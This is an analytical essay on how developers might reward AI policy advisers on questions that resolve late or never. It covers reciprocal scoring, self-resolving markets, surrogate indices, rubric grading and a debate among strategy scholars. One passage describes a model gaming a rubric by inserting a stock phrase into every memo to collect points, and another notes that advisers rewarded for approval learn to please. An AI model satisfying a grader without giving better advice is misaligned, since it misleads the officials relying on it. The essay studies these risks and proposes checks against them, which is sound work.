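If good short-run forecasters also judged the distant future better, developers could train on short-run questions and worry less about the long-run ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared the short-run accuracy of 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022 with their beliefs about long-run risks. By the time of the analysis, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risks, and the most accurate participants held much the same range of views as the whole group. They may still be better at judging the long run, because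 nobody yet knows who is right about it.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Intersubjective scoring compares a forecast with other people's judgments instead of the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues split forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and pay each forecaster for coming close to the other team's median. Forecasters can then learn within days how they scored on a question about 2036.

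Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could all settle on the same lazy guess. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. The lazy answer is zero, a quick search suggests 100 million, and careful modeling suggests 500 million. If they win a prize only when all three agree, agreeing on zero wins the prize just as well as agreeing on 500 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful modeling, they can win only by doing it too. More generally, a forecaster who expects the other team to be skilled and diligent does best by estimating the truth, because the other team's answer will probably be close to it.

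The researchers tested this on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for a prize for accuracy and another for a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, prizes went to people drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes each person considered likely, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, scoring −0.51 compared with −0.61.

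People will evidently look for the truth to match experts. But the superforecasters in this experiment were competing for an accuracy prize, so real outcomes still influenced the forecasts that people were trying to match. On a question that never resolves, nobody would have that incentive.

A second study came closer to the minister's problem. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies. The teams largely agreed on which policies would save the most lives that year, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but just under 317,000 people had died by the end of that September.

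The forecasters could have underestimated deaths and still ranked the policies correctly. Later research also found that banning large gatherings did comparatively little. The forecasters considered a stay-at-home order the best single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. However, the forecasters had in mind a stricter order than most American states imposed.

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using what they know. If a forecaster has found an obscure study of landlords and expects the other team to have missed it, she scores better by ignoring it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the study, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Fifty copies of the same AI model would protect against this much less, since a study that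 one copy misses is likely to be missed by the others too. Copies might also converge on a lazy answer more easily than strangers would.

The choice of panel matters when groups of experts disagree. In the 2022 tournament, specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-run threats, especially AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments. An adviser trained to predict the specialists would learn different answers from one trained on the superforecasters, and the score wouldn't show which adviser was better.

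### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a prediction market that can pay traders without a known outcome. Traders arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and state their own probability. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. The last few traders receive a flat fee. The market pays everyone else according to how much their forecast improved on the one before it, judged against the final forecast rather than the truth. The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the trader who made it had seen all the others.

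Scoring traders against the next forecast would encourage bluffing. Suppose the market stands at 50% and a trader's own evidence suggests 49%. An honest forecast earns her a score of about −0.693, where higher is better. If she claims 99% instead, the next trader, who has little information, assumes she must know something and also says about 99%. Her score rises to −0.055. If she is instead scored against the final trader's forecast, and enough well-informed traders come between them, their evidence outweighs her bluff and an honest forecast earns her the best score.

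Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium in their market, meaning that no trader gains by being the only one to forecast dishonestly. The proof requires traders to start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and hold evidence that is independent given the true answer. Housing analysts who have all read the same review of rent control don't meet the last condition, and the market would reward them for any mistake they share. Srinivasan and colleagues hadn't yet tested the market on people, and they call such tests the most important next step.

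### Effects that nobody will observe

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead the minister about the effect of a rent freeze if governments tend to impose one when rents are already climbing. To avoid this, Karger, Monrad and colleagues ask forecasters to imagine that the policy begins immediately and everything else stays the same.

With this wording, the question is about the policy's effect, which is what the minister needs to know. But the question will never resolve, because no government will introduce the policy overnight with everything else unchanged. An automated generator like the one Bosse and colleagues built could write thousands of conditional policy questions, but the developer would still have to choose between ordinary conditional questions, some of which will resolve, and causal ones, which need another kind of score.

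Researchers can also estimate long-run effects from early measures, called surrogates. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed a "surrogate index", which combines several of these measures into a prediction of a later outcome. Researchers first use older records to learn how the early measures relate to the outcome. They then estimate a policy's effect on the early measures, ideally from an experiment, and convert it into a predicted long-run effect.

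Suppose old records show that for every 1,000 fewer building permits a city issues over two years, it has 800 fewer rental flats eight years later. If a rent freeze reduces permits by 5,000 in its first two years, the predicted loss after ten years is 4,000 flats. An AI developer could train an adviser on that estimate after two years instead of waiting ten.

This works only if the freeze affects the ten-year stock entirely through the measures in the index, and if the old relationship still holds. Suppose landlords also stop repairing roofs, and 10,000 flats become uninhabitable in the ninth year. The true loss is then 14,000 flats, but the permit figures would not reveal the extra 10,000. A real example is the heart drugs of the 1980s, which steadied the heartbeat but killed patients.

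Adding repair spending to the index would help if landlords cut that spending early. Researchers can also test an index on old policies with known ten-year results, which gives surrogates a clear advantage over reciprocal scoring. A model trained on the index would still learn any errors that remained in it.

### Written criteria and useful explanations

For parts of advice that no event can settle, a developer can write a rubric, which is a list of what a good answer should contain. A second model checks the answer against each item, and the weighted total becomes the reward. Chai and colleagues improved a forecaster with a model's grades, so such grades can be informative, but they could confirm the improvement only because their test questions resolved.

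A rubric for the minister's memo might give two points for naming the groups that would lose from an extension, two for comparing it with a housing allowance and one for a clear recommendation. A model could earn the first two points by including "Owners and future renters may lose out" in every memo. The grader can easily check whether the memo mentions future renters, but not whether it takes their interests seriously. Training on the rubric could therefore recreate the bias toward easily checked questions within the discussion of values. The developer could instead ask the grader to judge overall how well the memo weighs each group's interests, but the reward would then depend on the grader's own views about owners and tenants.

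One safeguard is to keep some judges' ratings out of training. If rubric scores rise from 3 to 4.5 out of 5, but housing experts who have never seen the rubric prefer the new memos to the old ones only half the time, the model has probably learned to satisfy the rubric without giving better advice.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest grading explanations without a rubric by measuring whether they improve other people's forecasts. If a reader raises a forecast from 50% to 70% after reading an explanation and the event happens, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the explanation earns 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, the error rises to 0.49 and the explanation loses 0.24. This method therefore penalizes explanations that are persuasive but misleading.

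Developers could grade memos in this way by having another model make forecasts before and after reading them. This would reward good framing whenever it helped the reader anticipate events, but it would reward pointing out that rent is the wrong target only if that improved a forecast that resolved.

### Whether strategy can be made verifiable

Business scholars disagree about how much of this problem better measurement can solve. *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026) is a set of short essays that grew out of a conference debate in August 2025.

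Felipe Csaszar answers yes, if the field makes strategy verifiable. He argues that a learning system needs a clear signal of success, as a chess program has in winning and losing, and that strategy has lacked one. He asks for three kinds of measure:

- **Performance benchmarks**, such as predicting how share prices will react to a company's announcement or how a product launch will turn out.
- **Comparative evaluations**, in which experts rate plans by AI and by people for novelty, feasibility and expected value.
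- **Capability assessments**, which test the qualities we would want in a chief executive, such as domain knowledge, attitude to risk and causal reasoning.

The benchmarks would mostly reward short-run prediction. Share prices are a partial exception because they reflect traders' guesses about profits many years away, which makes them a kind of intersubjective score. But they reflect only what shareholders expect to gain. The minister might be able to use housing companies' share prices to estimate how much a freeze would cost landlords, but she would learn almost nothing from them about its value to tenants.

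Expert ratings can cover more of a plan, and AI has done well on them. Csaszar cites a 2024 study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading startup accelerator. Ozzie Gooen, who works on AI tools for forecasting and estimation, similarly argues that models already do well at work that is hard to verify. If he is right, developers may not need to score every part of advice to get good advice. But the investors judged only the documents, and nobody ran the businesses to see which plans worked. We also can't infer from a model's good performance now that it would keep performing well through a long training run that rewarded only forecasts.

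Teppo Felin thinks AI can't do strategy, because strategy depends on causal theories about the future, while models learn patterns from the past. He imagines a language model trained on every scientific text available in 1633. If asked about Galileo, it would repeat the orthodox view that the Earth doesn't move around the Sun. He also cites a study of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning and other data tools. They chose more companies that resembled past successes and were less likely to back the unusual ones that became rare, major successes.

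Felin's general claim is too strong. People also learn only from the past, as Csaszar replies, and Karim Lakhani points out in another of the essays that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of aviation research. By July 2025 AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which sets new problems every year. Mathematical proofs can be checked, so this result supports Csaszar's view that models learn quickly from a clear signal, but it doesn't resolve Felin's worry about a minister facing a housing market unlike any in the records.

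Felin cites research in which disagreement among judges was the best predictor of a startup's success. If something similar holds for policy, rewarding forecasters for matching the median would penalize some of the most valuable ideas. He also describes language models that researchers in Zurich trained only on texts from before a cutoff, such as 1913. Felin says these models can't reason usefully about the future, but his essay gives no forecasting scores for them. They might help developers with the horizon problem, since a model that has read nothing after 1913 could train on twenty-year questions with known answers. It's unclear whether lessons about the 1920s and 1930s would carry over to rental housing in 2036.

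Mari Sako approaches strategy as a profession, like medicine or law, and divides the work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. She expects AI to have the most difficulty with treatment, which means deciding what to do in a particular case and carrying it out. She notes that a professional must first formulate the problem, which an exam would supply. On her account, even excellent scores on Csaszar's benchmarks would leave out the most valuable thing an adviser could tell the minister, which is to worry about construction near jobs instead of rent.

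Csaszar recommends using AI where outcomes are verifiable and feedback is quick. He would keep human oversight where the stakes are high and feedback is weak, which is mostly the case for a rent freeze.

### How far the remedies reach values

Clusters, surrogates and self-resolving markets all assume that a question has a correct answer. The question of how many flats the country will lose to a freeze by 2036 has one, even though nobody will observe it directly. Surrogates look best for such questions when past policies have left long records. Without those records, a cluster may still give early warning. Reciprocal scoring is more of a last resort, because skilled people can agree and still be badly wrong.

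A developer could also apply reciprocal scoring to the weighing of interests, by training a model to predict how a panel would compare a sitting tenant's security with a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. Even perfect predictions would only show the panel's opinion. The developer chooses the panel, and one made up mostly of tenants would probably favor tenants. The minister might like to know what different groups think, but she would still need a reason to side with one of them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that policy rankings inevitably mix judgments of fact with judgments of value.

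They do suggest a check that applies to values without requiring a correct answer. Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend $10 billion a year on watching for asteroids. If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, it shouldn't matter whether the program already exists or is a new proposal. A researcher could similarly ask an adviser whether to extend an existing rent freeze and whether to introduce an identical new one. An adviser that supports only the extension should be able to give a reason, such as tenants having made plans that depend on the freeze. Training could penalize unexplained reversals. But an adviser that always favored tenants, or always favored owners, would still pass this check.

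James Evans, another contributor to the strategy debate, would show users the disagreement instead of resolving it for them. In experiments he describes, people who received a single credible recommendation from an AI felt confident but were poor at telling true information from false. They did better when they watched AIs argue for positions on either side of their own. A ministry could have one adviser make the case for sitting tenants and another the case for future renters, without first agreeing on how much each group matters. The experiments tested whether people could recognize true information, so they don't show that such a debate would improve a minister's judgment about values. The developer would also have to choose the reward carefully, because advisers trained to win the minister's agreement would again be learning from approval.
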